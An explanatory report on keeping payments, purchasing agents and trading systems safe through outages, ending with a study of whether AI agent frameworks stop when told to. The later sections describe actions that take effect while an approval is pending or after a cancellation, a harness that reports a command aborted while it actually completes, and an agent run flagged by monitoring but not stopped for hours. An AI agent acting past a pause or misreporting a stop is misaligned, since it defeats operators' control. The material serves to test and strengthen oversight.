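Settlement ran until midnight, six hours past the normal deadline, and cleared most of the queue. Some payments still arrived too late for banks to process on Friday. Reuters reported that more than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly and poor, received their welfare payments late, and that many Austrians received their salaries or pensions late. PostTrade 360's *T2 and T2S outage made for scare over FMI resilience* reports that T2 and T2S rejected some queued instructions, which banks had to send again. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, recorded a sharp rise in trades that failed to settle on time.

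If staff expect their salaries on Friday, the payment is not urgent on Thursday morning but becomes urgent by Thursday night. The ECB's guide lets banks submit the payments that matter most to their business, because a payment can become critical as an outage goes on. AI purchasing agents need a similar rule. An order for factory parts might wait in the ordinary queue at first, then move to a person's list a few hours before the supplier's last shipment.

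Extending the day also has limits. Körner (2026), in *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays*, reports how late 107 institutions can keep their own systems running without significant effort. Sixty-six (62%) can do so until at least 10 pm, but only 36 can do so until midnight, when T2 actually closed. The central system was working again by then, but many of the institutions that depended on it may have been struggling to keep operating.

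The latest appropriate closing time in the ECB's guide is now 10 pm, according to Körner (2026) in *Operational matters*. If banks need *X* hours to settle every critical payment through ECONS II, crisis managers must decide to start using it no later than *X* hours before 10 pm. With *X* = 5, the deadline on the day of the outage would have been 5 pm, when the move to the backup was 15 minutes from completion. Waiting a little longer would have been right that day, but if the move had failed, too few hours would have remained to settle the payments by hand.

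Opening the contingency system, ECONS II, early is easier than using it to close the business day. After a previous incident, the ECB's *Regular reporting on operational matters* (2024) noted that activating ECONS II is not complicated and that central banks can open it just as a precaution. In 2025 they opened it 75 minutes after T2 failed. The ECB also runs a live trial at least once a year so that bank staff can practise typing in payments before an outage.

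Further outages followed on 29 June and 6 July 2026, when a software update disrupted T2, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*. The July outage lasted less than an hour.

### The most that disconnected parties can spend

An exposure cap is the most that may be spent or risked without central confirmation. Suppose *N* parties lose contact with the account and with one another, and each has an allowance of *a*. None of them can see what the others spend, so in the worst case they all spend everything:

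maximum spending = *N* × *a*.

If the account holds a balance *B*, the maximum overspend is *Na* − *B*, or zero if that is negative. A card issuer has to plan for empty accounts, where *B* is zero and the whole of *Na* could be lost. With a million cards and a limit of 3,000 kronor each, that would be 3 billion kronor. Actual losses should be far smaller, because most customers have money and repay what they spent. The maximum holds however badly the parties behave, as long as something they cannot alter enforces each allowance.

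A company can set the allowances so that its agents can't overspend. If five agents share $100,000 and each holds $20,000, they can't spend more than the total. They don't need to communicate during the outage because each received its share beforehand, which the CAP theorem allows.

The drawback is that money sits idle. The table shows five agents with a shared budget of $100,000. The last column assumes that only one of them has anything to buy.

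| Allowance per agent | Most they can spend | Largest possible overspend | Money the one busy agent cannot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $50,000 | none | $90,000 |
| $20,000 | $100,000 | none | $80,000 |
| $30,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| $60,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |

Under an equal split, an agent cannot send a $60,000 order even if the other four are idle. A company that knows which agent places the large orders could give that agent $60,000 and the others $10,000 each. The total is still $100,000, so the agents cannot overspend.

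Banks also tie up money to keep payments going during an outage. Some payment systems that settle through T2 hold money there in advance and can continue settling in their own books while T2 is down. The ECB warns that relying on this too heavily could split up money that banks need elsewhere. These accounts held between €14.7 billion and €32.7 billion in 2025. The peak, in December, was only about 1.3% of the banks' excess liquidity, so the reserve seems to constrain them little. A company that divides its entire budget among its agents would be much more constrained.

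The calculation depends on counting *N* correctly. If the coordination layer treats a silent agent as dead and gives its replacement a fresh $20,000, six parties can spend a total of $120,000. The replacement should receive nothing until the old agent's allowance has expired. Each agent's software should also record every amount before sending the order, so that the record of its spending survives a restart. If allowances renew daily without central confirmation, a three-day outage triples the cap.

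### Escrow and bounded counters

Database researchers worked out most of this long before purchasing agents existed. In *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), O'Neil described how several transactions can draw on the same quantity without waiting for one another to finish. Each transaction first reserves the amount it may need.

Suppose the ledger holds $100,000 and agent A reserves $45,000 for an order it has yet to confirm. The final balance could be $55,000 or $100,000, so the ledger treats only $55,000 as available. Agent B can reserve $50,000, because the balance covers it whether or not A goes ahead. The guaranteed balance is now $5,000, so the ledger refuses agent C's request for $10,000. If A cancels, its $45,000 becomes available again. The ledger never has to lock the whole budget while A's order is unconfirmed, but every agent must be able to reach the ledger to make a reservation.

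Balegas, Serra and colleagues removed that requirement in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015). Their bounded counter divides the right to reduce a number among several copies of a database. Each copy can spend its own rights without contacting the others, and can pass unused rights to another copy that it can still reach. Applied to an agent, the rule is

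available = first allowance + received − given away − spent.

Suppose agents A and B can reach each other but not the ledger. Each has a $20,000 spending limit, and A needs $35,000. B first records that it has given away $15,000, then tells A. B now has $5,000 and A has $35,000, so their combined limit is unchanged. If the message gets lost, neither agent can use the $15,000 until B resends it and A receives it. The reverse order would be worse, because if B crashed after telling A but before recording the transfer, both agents could spend the same $15,000.

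Transfers make a small allowance more useful because idle agents can pass what they haven't used to a busy one, but transfers don't help an agent that can't reach any others. A company can prepare for that case by studying past orders and setting each agent's allowance to a level that would have covered, say, nine out of ten orders on a normal day. The remaining orders would wait in a queue.

An allowance also cannot move money while the settlement layer is down. A knows from the allowance that the company can afford an order, but the supplier still has to ship before it is paid. The supplier needs something like Sweden's floor limit, an amount that the buyer or a bank guarantees even if the payment later fails.

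### What to write in the queue

A sound queue has to record more than the order itself, because the world may have changed by the time the agent can send it. Suppose agent A wants 400 sensors for the factory, and the ledger fails before the order goes out. The company has told its agents to queue all orders above $10,000 during an outage. A's entry might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
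| Idempotency key | A-0417, created once and kept for every retry |
| Order | 400 sensors at $45 each, $18,000 in total |
| Money set aside | $18,000 of A's $20,000 allowance |
| Conditions | The price is at most $45, and the factory still needs the sensors |
| Expiry time | Thursday, 5 pm |
| Status | Not sent |

The software should set money aside when it adds the order to the queue. Otherwise A could queue five orders of $18,000 with only enough money for one. The expiry time should be based on the last moment the order would still be useful. If the sensors must leave the warehouse on Thursday evening, an order sent on Friday is of little use. Well before the order expires, the software should alert a person who may be able to buy the sensors by phone.

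An agent can safely cancel an order it never sent. If it sent the order but got no reply, the money has to stay reserved until someone knows the outcome.

When the ledger returns, the software can work through the queue as follows:

1. Keep new orders on hold and confirm that the ledger accepts writes and shows a believable balance.
2. Look up every order that an agent may have sent before or during the outage, using its original key, and leave it with a person if the outcome remains unclear.
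3. Remove expired and cancelled entries that the agents never sent, and release the money set aside for them.
4. Check each remaining entry's conditions against current information.
5. Ask the ledger to approve the orders that pass, starting with the most urgent, and send them a few at a time with their original keys.
6. Record each result and tell the agent or person concerned about every order that did not go out.

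Some entries depend on others. If A queued an order and then a request to cancel it, sending the cancellation first would leave the company with 400 unwanted sensors. Urgent entries may therefore move ahead of unrelated ones, but never ahead of entries they depend on.

Suppose the ledger returns on Thursday at 2 pm. A's order has not expired, the factory still needs the sensors, and A never sent the order. But the supplier has raised the price from $45 to $52. The purchase would now cost 400 × $52 = $20,800, which breaks the price condition and exceeds A's $20,000 allowance. The software drops the entry, releases the $18,000 and reports the new price.

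The company may still want the sensors, but buying them at $52 is a new decision. A could compare other suppliers or ask a manager for more money before 5 pm. Any new order needs a new key. Changing the price in the old entry would be a mistake, because a supplier that had received the first order after all might recognise the key and return the old result.

If the price had fallen to $41, the condition would still hold. The order would cost $16,400, and A would get back $1,600 of its allowance.

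As with Amazon's slow Enactor, a check can go out of date before the order takes effect. For example, the supplier might raise its price a second after the check. The order should therefore include the highest price A will accept, so that the supplier's system can reject the order if the price is higher at the moment of sale. The ledger should also check the budget when it records the purchase.

### Payment protocols for agents

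In 2025, several companies published protocols that let agents pay. With Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user signs a mandate stating what an agent may buy. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol passes the seller a payment token that is valid only for a certain amount and time. Coinbase's x402 lets an agent pay for data or a web service with a signed transfer of digital currency.

These controls help in an outage because they limit how much an agent can spend and for how long. But in their 2025 versions, none of the three seems to include an outage mode like Sweden's, which sets how much a seller may accept without confirmation and who bears the loss. An agent can receive an error message when a payment fails, but the buyer's and seller's own software must then decide whether to wait, deliver anyway or call a person.

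An agent paying through x402 usually signs an authorisation that includes the amount, a single-use number and an expiry time. The single-use number prevents the seller from collecting on it twice. But if the agent signs a $500 payment and gets no response, the seller can still collect until the authorisation expires. The agent should count the $500 as spent until then, and afterwards check whether the transfer went through. If it signs a second authorisation in the meantime, it may pay twice.

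A short expiry time protects the buyer from a late payment, but it can hurt a seller who delivers before settlement. Suppose the authorisation lasts ten minutes and settlement is down for an hour. A seller who has already delivered then holds an expired authorisation and has to ask the agent for another. Swedish shops can wait a week to collect because the card scheme was built for late collection.

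Agents that pay by card may benefit from stand-in processing when an issuer is down, because the purchase still reaches the card network. They cannot use Sweden's offline method, which needs a chip in a terminal and a person to enter a PIN. A company and a regular supplier could write their own floor limit into their contract. During an outage, the supplier might ship parts orders of up to $2,000 at the buyer's risk, with a limit of $10,000 in total before settlement resumes, and hold anything larger until the payment clears.

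## Automated trading when the exchange link or the blockchain stops

Stopping after a lost connection is usually safe for a purchasing agent but often not for a trading program, because the program's existing orders stay at the exchange, where anyone may accept them at the old price. Many trading programs follow fixed rules and contain no language model, but an AI agent that trades would have the same problem.

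Suppose a program offers to sell two bitcoin at $75,000 each and then loses its connection. The price rises to $76,500, and another trader buys both at $75,000. The owner has sold them for $3,000 less than they were worth, although the program did nothing after the break.

In *Add cancel on disconnect feature*, a customer of the Canadian exchange NDAX complains of this problem. The customer says a 1% price rise during a disconnection costs about $2,000, and that these losses total several thousand dollars a year. The customer therefore avoids placing orders above $10,000, which leaves less for other traders to trade against. The loss figures are one trader's estimates, but many exchanges now offer to cancel a trader's orders when the trader's program stops sending messages.

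### Cancel-on-disconnect

With cancel-on-disconnect, the trading program sends heartbeats to the exchange, which cancels the orders placed over that connection when the heartbeats stop. According to Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*, this prevents orders from getting stuck in an unknown state.

Exchanges wait different lengths of time before cancelling a disconnected trader's orders. Deribit, a derivatives exchange, cancels them after about five seconds without a heartbeat. The basic service in the Toronto Stock Exchange's *Cancel on Disconnect* waits for two heartbeat periods without a message. Bybit's *Set Disconnect Cancel All* gives the program ten seconds by default to reconnect. Cboe recommends a heartbeat every five seconds, but only if the trader's line is fast and reliable enough.

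At Deribit, a normal logout also cancels the orders. So does a second login with the same key, because it ends the first session. An operator who starts a new copy of an agent before shutting down the old one could therefore cancel the old copy's orders. Reconnecting does not restore cancelled orders, so the program has to submit them again. That seems right, since the danger came from the orders' old prices.

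### How many lost renewals a timer survives

A timed "cancel all" command works without a permanent connection. With the command in Kraken's *Cancel on Disconnect*, a trading program asks the exchange to cancel every order in the account after, say, 60 seconds, and each new request restarts the countdown. The timer runs in the exchange's trading engine, so it works even if the program has crashed.

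Kraken recommends a 60-second timeout and a renewal every 15 to 30 seconds. If *T* is the timeout, *p* the time between renewals and *d* any extra delay in the message that finally gets through, the orders survive *k* lost renewals in a row when

(*k* + 1)*p* + *d* < *T*.

If the program renews the 60-second timer every 15 seconds, it can lose two renewals in a row without the timer expiring, because the third arrives at 45 seconds. If it loses the third too, the next is due at 60 seconds, just as the timer expires. If it renews every 30 seconds, the next renewal after a single loss is also due just as the timer expires.

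| Time between renewals | Lost renewals in a row that the orders safely survive | How long orders stay live after the connection breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4 | 50 to 60 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 2 | 45 to 60 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 40 to 60 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 0 | 30 to 60 seconds |

Kraken says its values, a renewal every 15 to 30 seconds with a 60-second timeout, keep orders in place during a brief disconnection. With renewals every 30 seconds, this works only if the disconnection falls between two renewals or the program immediately retries a failed renewal. Renewing every 15 seconds is safer, and BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* also uses a 15-second renewal and a 60-second timeout as its example.

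The cost of a false trigger varies widely between traders. Suppose a program earns $100 an hour by offering to buy slightly below the market price and sell slightly above it. If a false trigger removes its orders for six minutes, the program misses about $10 of income and loses its place in the queue at each price. The $3,000 loss in the bitcoin example equals the income missed in 300 such interruptions, so this program should use a short timeout.

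Now suppose a trader holds $200,000 of bitcoin and has placed a stop-loss, an order to sell automatically if the price falls by 2%. It should limit the loss to about $4,000. A false trigger cancels the stop-loss along with everything else, and the price falls by 10% before anyone notices. The trader loses $20,000, about $16,000 more than if the stop-loss had stayed in place.

Cancelling every order is therefore not safe for every account. Deribit's *Cancel on Disconnect* covers only orders the trader has tagged, so a trader can tag orders that become dangerous with age and leave protective orders untagged. In Nexus' *Set cancel-on-disconnect*, the feature is off by default, because a brief disconnection should not cancel an order left in place on purpose.

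After Kraken's timer fires, it stays off until the program sets it again, so a program that reconnects and places new orders without setting the timer has no protection. Polymarket's *Set Auto-Cancel* works the same way and allows at most ten triggers a day, which an unreliable connection could use up before the day ends.

A renewal, like a heartbeat, can keep arriving while the agent trades on an hour-old price, which keeps the bad orders live. It would be better for a separate program to send the renewals, and only while prices are fresh and the agent is within its limits.

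### What European rules require of an emergency cancel

A timer helps when a program goes silent, but a firm also needs a way to stop a program that is still running but working badly. RTS 6, the European Union's regulation for investment firms that trade by algorithm, requires one. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, which also remains in British law, calls it "kill functionality". The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that record, a firm with one faulty algorithm might have to cancel the orders of all the others.

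ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures rather than a single switch, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. This is a useful standard for companies whose agents run on several platforms. If five teams must each decide to stop their own agents, some agents will keep running while the teams try to reach one another.

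A firm that cancels its unexecuted orders still owns any shares it has already bought, and their price may be falling. RTS 6 therefore also requires other arrangements for managing open orders and positions, and firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. Firms must test these arrangements every year. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and firms must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach one another outside trading hours.

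An emergency cancel that runs on the firm's own computers fails when those computers lose their connection. The companion rules for exchanges, reproduced in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), require the exchange to cancel a member's unexecuted orders on request if the member is technically unable to do it. The member can then stop its program by phone, even if the program does not respond to commands or cannot be reached.

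RTS 6 also requires firms to limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat without review. When a strategy reaches its limit, the system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Nothing in the chapter exempts algorithms that use AI. A supervisory briefing from ESMA (2026) touches on AI in trading.

### How Coinbase reopened its exchange

On 7 May 2026, cooling failed at an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and nearly all trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halted at 7:48 pm Eastern time. Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) explains that the matching engine, which pairs buyers with sellers, ran on five machines in one building for speed. It needed at least three machines to work, and only two were left. Coinbase had no automatic way to switch to another building, which Gergely's *Reliability fail* calls "incredibly amateurish" for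 a company of that size.

By 12:06 am engineers had enough machines running again, but the markets stayed shut. A separate failure in the message system that Amazon runs for Coinbase had kept the exchange from calculating fees, and without fees there were no price quotes. The exchange reopened in cancel-only mode at 2:25 am. It then held an auction, in which an exchange typically collects orders and matches them at a single price, before resuming full trading at 3:49 am.

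The orders on the books were more than six and a half hours old by 2:25 am. If full trading had resumed immediately, the fastest programs could have traded against every order whose price was out of date. Cancel-only mode let owners withdraw their orders first, but only if they could connect to the exchange. Trading on the website and app did not return until 5:30 am, and then only partly, so customers with a direct connection could trade for 101 minutes before everyone else.

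Under Kraken's *Platform outage options*, a restart of its derivatives exchange includes a period when customers may cancel orders or place new ones that wait for a buyer or seller, but no trades take place. Stop-losses stay inactive, and Kraken suspends liquidations, in which it forcibly closes the position of a customer whose collateral has become too small. The period has no fixed length and ends when Kraken has finished checking its systems. Any customer still short of collateral then faces liquidation as usual.

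On Kraken's main exchange, a timer left running when the trading engine goes down cancels all of the account's orders when the engine comes back, whether the downtime was "planned or otherwise", according to Kraken's *Cancel All Orders After X*. Kraken recommends turning the timer off before scheduled maintenance. A trader who does this keeps the orders but has to check their prices afterwards.

### Rollups and the Starknet halts

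A blockchain can stop as well. Many agents that pay in digital currency are likely to use rollups, which process transactions cheaply and then post a compressed record of them to a main blockchain such as Ethereum. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a rollup built for service calls and payments between AI agents. Most rollups rely on a single central sequencer, the program that puts transactions in order, according to Basis Desk's *Rollup Sequencers Explained* (2026), so the whole rollup stops if the sequencer fails.

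Spare sequencers do not always prevent an outage. The rollup Starknet failed on 2 September 2025, just after it had gone from one sequencer to three. Starknet (2025) describes three failures in a row, only the first of which had an external cause.

At 2:20 am UTC, the services that supply data from Ethereum failed, and the three sequencers had different versions of that data. One proposed transactions that the others could not confirm, so the network slowed almost to a halt. Staff reset the sequencers by hand and got the network moving again at 3:57. But the manual procedure skipped checks that normally run automatically, and the sequencers produced two conflicting blocks.

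Starknet later builds a mathematical proof that each batch of transactions is correct, and this step exposed the conflict at 4:10. Staff halted the network at 4:37 because they might have to undo any further transactions. They returned the network to the last good block, which discarded about an hour of activity, and resumed at 7:42.

Returning to the earlier block erased the Starknet transactions that came after it, but messages from Ethereum ran a second time. Some of these messages relied on the erased transactions, so they failed, and the failures triggered a bug in the software that executes transactions. Staff halted the network again at 10:43, discarded about 20 more minutes of transactions and restored service at 1:41 pm. Starknet counts about nine hours of halted or degraded service in all.

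An agent system that restores its ledger from a backup and then replays its message queue could fail in the same way. Suppose the backup is an hour old, and the queue holds an instruction for agent B to pay for an order that agent A placed half an hour ago. The restored ledger has no record of that order. Before replaying any messages, the software has to check that everything they rely on still exists.

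On 5 January 2026 Starknet stopped again, this time for 4 hours and 35 minutes. Starknet (2026) traces the halt to a mistake in undoing failed transactions. Suppose a stored number is 10. One function calls a second function, which changes the number to 7. The first function then changes it to 5 and fails. The software should have restored the number to 10 but restored it to 7. Staff received an alert at 9:36 am and halted the network at 9:42, and everything since 9:24 was lost.

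An agent that delivered a report after seeing a payment accepted at 9:30 would have lost the payment. The faulty results never became final on Ethereum, so an agent that waited for finality before delivering would have avoided the loss. For small sums, waiting may be worse than risking the loss. Starknet plans to compare the two calculations right after each transaction and halt automatically if they differ, which should leave less to undo.

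These halts still happen. The Defiant reported that Base, another large rollup, stopped producing blocks for about two hours. Starknet stalled again on 6 October 2026 after an upgrade, according to Pingoru's *Starknet Mainnet block production stalled* (2026).

### Forcing a transaction through

Many rollups have a slower route, called forced inclusion, for transactions that the sequencer does not process. The user pays the main blockchain's higher fee to send the transaction to a program there, which puts it in a queue. A working sequencer normally picks it up within minutes. If the sequencer has not done so after a fixed delay, the rollup's rules require everyone running its software to accept the transaction anyway.

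In 2025 the delay was about 24 hours on Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, and 12 hours in Optimism's standard software. A shorter delay would help users sooner, but forced transactions could then disrupt the order of the sequencer's own transactions whenever it had a brief fault.

Forced inclusion protects people against an operator who disappears or refuses to serve them. With these delays, it would have come too late to help in the Starknet halts of September 2025 and January 2026 or the Base halt, which all ended in under 12 hours. It also can't get around a bug like Starknet's in January, because a forced transaction runs through the same faulty software.

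An agent cannot take back a forced transaction once it is queued. The transaction may take effect within minutes of a restart or a day later, at whatever price then applies, so the agent should give it a price limit and an expiry time. If the agent has already sent the same payment by the normal route, both copies should carry the same idempotency key.

### The waiting period before liquidations

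Lending programs on a rollup take digital currency as collateral and lend against it. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part or all of the loan and take collateral worth slightly more in return. This is called liquidation, and it protects the people whose money the program has lent out. During a halt, prices keep moving elsewhere, but borrowers can't add collateral. When the rollup restarts, automated liquidators can act within seconds, before most borrowers notice it is back.

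Some lending programs therefore block liquidations for a while after a restart. One hour is a common setting. Suppose a borrower owes $10,000 against ether worth $15,000, and the program allows liquidation when the debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. During a halt the ether falls to $12,000. The limit is now

0.8 × $12,000 = $9,600,

so the borrower has an hour to repay $400 or add $500 of ether. If liquidators instead repaid half the debt and took a 5% bonus, the borrower would lose $250.

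That hour puts the lenders' money at risk. If liquidators had acted at once, the $12,000 of ether would have comfortably covered the debt. If the ether falls by another quarter during the hour, it is worth only $9,000, and the lenders are $1,000 short. Liquidators also earn nothing from borrowers who repay in time. If the price recovers within the hour, borrowers keep their collateral without doing anything.

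Borrowers do not all benefit equally either. An hour at 3 am gives an agent that watches the loan plenty of time to act, but is of little use to a person who is asleep. A borrower who knows about forced inclusion can also send a repayment through the main blockchain during the halt, so it is already queued when the sequencer returns.

Version 3 of the lending program Aave limits the lenders' risk by making an exception to the waiting period. It multiplies the value of the collateral by the 80% limit and divides the result by the debt, which gives 0.96 for the borrower above. Loans between 0.95 and 1 get the waiting period, but liquidators may act immediately on loans below 0.95. The borrower's loan would fall below 0.95 if the ether were worth less than $11,875. The exception seems sensible because these loans are the most likely to cost the lenders money.

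### A supplier's timer and a restart rule for purchasing agents

A company could ask its suppliers to stop its purchasing agents the way exchanges stop trading programs. Suppose agent A reserves 400 sensors, and the supplier's system releases them after an hour unless A renews the reservation. If A renews every 15 minutes, two renewals in a row can fail without the reservation lapsing. If A crashes or someone takes it offline, the reservation lapses and the company owes nothing. The supplier needs only its own clock to enforce this, so it works even if A is ignoring instructions.

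Automatically cancelling reservations when the agent goes silent would be a bad idea for parts that the factory can't do without, for the same reason that cancelling a stop-loss is dangerous. The supplier should keep those reservations and phone a named person at the company instead. Automatic cancellation can't recall orders that have already shipped, so somebody has to arrange a return.

The company should write a rule for restarting before an outage happens. For the first half-hour after the ledger comes back, agents and staff might be allowed to cancel or correct queued orders but not send any. A named manager then allows sending to resume. The delay lets the company drop purchases it no longer wants, but suppliers have to wait and may sell the goods to someone else. The manager also needs authority to release a single order early, for example if it has to go on the last truck of the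 day and that truck leaves in 20 minutes.

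## Tests of whether agent frameworks stop when told to

A manager who holds back orders after an outage relies on the agents' software to hold them. That software is usually an agent framework, a library that runs an agent's steps, calls its tools and saves its progress. The major frameworks can pause an agent until a person approves an action, cancel a run, or end one that takes too long. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks and found that none of the frameworks did everything an operator would reasonably expect.

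Khan sets out four expectations:

1. While an agent waits for approval, none of its guarded actions takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When the agent resumes, no action takes effect a second time.
4. Once the software has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer undo it, for example when it sends an order to the supplier. An agent may therefore keep drafting and calculating during a pause without breaking any of the four.

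No framework formally promises all this. Khan infers operators' expectations from the controls' names, practical guides and the documentation. According to the documentation of LangGraph, one of the six frameworks, developers can "pause graph execution at specific points", which sounds like pausing the whole workflow, not just one branch. Khan calls the failures mismatches between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves the frameworks' maintainers to decide which are bugs.

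### Six frameworks and no language model

Each test is the smallest workflow that could show one kind of failure. Ordinary functions replace the language model, so a failure can only come from the framework. The tool adds a line to a log instead of sending a real payment or email. It does this at the point where the real action would become irrevocable, so the log shows when and how often the action took effect. Khan decided what would count as a failure before running each test, and got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

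The frameworks run parallel work in different ways. LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LangGraph.js, work in rounds. LlamaIndex Workflows reacts to events, Microsoft Agent Framework passes messages between components, and the OpenAI Agents SDK lets a model call several tools in one turn. CrewAI gives agents roles in a crew.

| Framework | Action runs while a parallel approval is pending | Action repeats on resuming | Action lands after a cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
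|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Lands before the software reports the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

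The version of CrewAI in these tests let a person review an action only after it had happened. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing the damage when one agent in a group goes wrong, lists a newer CrewAI release in which a company can run its own check before each tool call. If the check fails with some types of error, the call still goes through.

### An approval that pauses only its own branch

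The first column of the table shows the most serious failure. Suppose a purchasing agent built on LangGraph plans to buy a $60,000 machine and $45,000 worth of tools for it. The company wants a manager to approve the plan, but the developer has put the approval request in the branch that buys the machine. A parallel branch buys the tools.

1. LangGraph starts both branches in the same round.
2. The first branch asks for approval and stops.
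3. The second branch sends the $45,000 order, because nothing in that branch makes it wait.
4. The round ends, LangGraph reports that the workflow has paused, and the manager sees the request.
5. The manager rejects the plan, and the company now owns $45,000 of tools for a machine it will not buy.

The manager could not stop the order by answering faster, because it goes out before anyone can answer. Khan tried pauses of up to two seconds, and the parallel action went ahead in all 20 runs at each pause length. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the rejection.

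To check that the small test programs had not caused the result, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval and up to three actions. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later rounds ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval in its own branch. The pause stops LangGraph from starting another round but lets the current one finish.

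As a precaution, the developer can put the approval before the point where the workflow splits, so that both orders wait for it.

One could object that LangGraph worked as configured, because the developer never required approval for the tools. Khan replies that someone who requires approval before a refund is not thinking about how the software schedules its branches. This reply is persuasive when the approval is meant to cover a whole plan, as it is here. It is less persuasive when the two actions are unrelated, since a company may not want a $200 order for gloves to wait for a decision about a machine. The documentation should at least warn developers about this behavior, but Khan found no framework whose documentation did.

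### Actions that repeat or arrive late

After an approval, LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning. If the step reserves 400 sensors and then asks the manager to approve the purchase, the agent reserves 400 more after the approval. LangGraph's documentation mentions the restart, so a developer can move the reservation to an earlier step, which LangGraph does not repeat, or give it an idempotency key. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid the problem by saving completed work and reusing it.

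Whether a cancellation works depends on how the tool runs. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on its own thread, a separate line of execution that the framework cannot interrupt, could still carry out an action after the software had reported the cancellation. Three of the five passed a test with an asynchronous tool, which regularly hands control back and can be stopped when it does. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools finished their work. The same cancel button can therefore reliably stop one of an agent's tools but fail to stop another, and the person pressing it cannot see which tools it will stop.

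When a tool runs past its deadline, CrewAI confusingly keeps the caller waiting until the tool has finished, then reports a timeout. If the tool was ordering parts, an employee who reads "timed out" and places the order again will buy them twice. The OpenAI Agents SDK handles this better because it does not let a developer attach a timeout to a tool that the SDK cannot interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem while building the agent.

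Software that a person uses directly can also give a false report when told to stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and permissions. In one test, somebody pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished. About 30 seconds after the report, the harness exited with a success code. This happened in all three attempts.

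The model also needs an accurate account of the stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends separate messages for an action that did not run, an action that did not finish, and a request that closed without anyone refusing it. In one case it describes, a stop closed an approval request and the model received the message "denied, do not retry". A purchasing agent given this message would drop an order that no manager had refused.

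When an agent passes work to other agents or services, the company's stop command may reach only the first agent. According to *Airlock*, the Model Context Protocol allows a receiver to ignore a cancellation. A2A, a protocol agents use to give one another tasks, doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. It also has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so an operator has to list them and cancel each one.

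A stop that should be automatic may never start. Citing OpenAI's own account, Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that in September 2026 monitoring flagged a training run within about 12 minutes. The run did not stop automatically, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

### How often models make the dangerous plan

In many agents, the model determines which tools run in parallel by requesting several in the same turn. Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each, with one tool that made an important change and two harmless lookup tools. When GPT-4o requested the change, it also requested a lookup in the same turn 14% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

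These averages combine tasks with very different results. GPT-4o combined the two in 75% of runs on a clean-up task and in none on a transfer task, while Claude combined them in none of the clean-up runs and 34% of the transfer runs.

The service that connects a company to a model can affect results as much as the model itself. When Khan reached Llama 3.3 through a service that offers many companies' models, Llama almost never combined requests. Through another provider, it combined them 8% of the time overall and 90% of the time on the clean-up task. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models on the first service also never combined two harmless lookups in 90 trials, so the low rate there does not necessarily reflect caution. A company should therefore measure the rate in its own setup rather than rely on a published rate for the model.

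The models are also fairly old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models than those tested. Newer models may combine requests more or less often.

Khan then connected four models to a running LangGraph workflow and gave them the three tasks most likely to cause trouble.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
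| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| All four | 215 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model combined a change with a lookup, the change took effect before the decision. The same happened when Khan repeated the GPT-4o runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and LangGraph.js.

The total of 215 comes from a test workflow in which Khan put the approval request in one branch and the important change in the other. In the models' plans, only a harmless lookup ran beside the change. The random workflows suggest that if the approval had come directly before the change, LangGraph would have held the change and let only the lookup run. The live runs confirm that the framework behaves the same way with real models, but they do not show that an approval placed directly before the change fails in 18% of cases.

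Two important changes in the same turn are a more realistic danger, because requiring approval for one does not stop the other. On τ-bench, other researchers' benchmark of customer service tasks for shops and airlines, models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a guarded change also contained a lookup. Claude always made one change at a time, but GPT-4o made two or more in 9 of its 52 turns.

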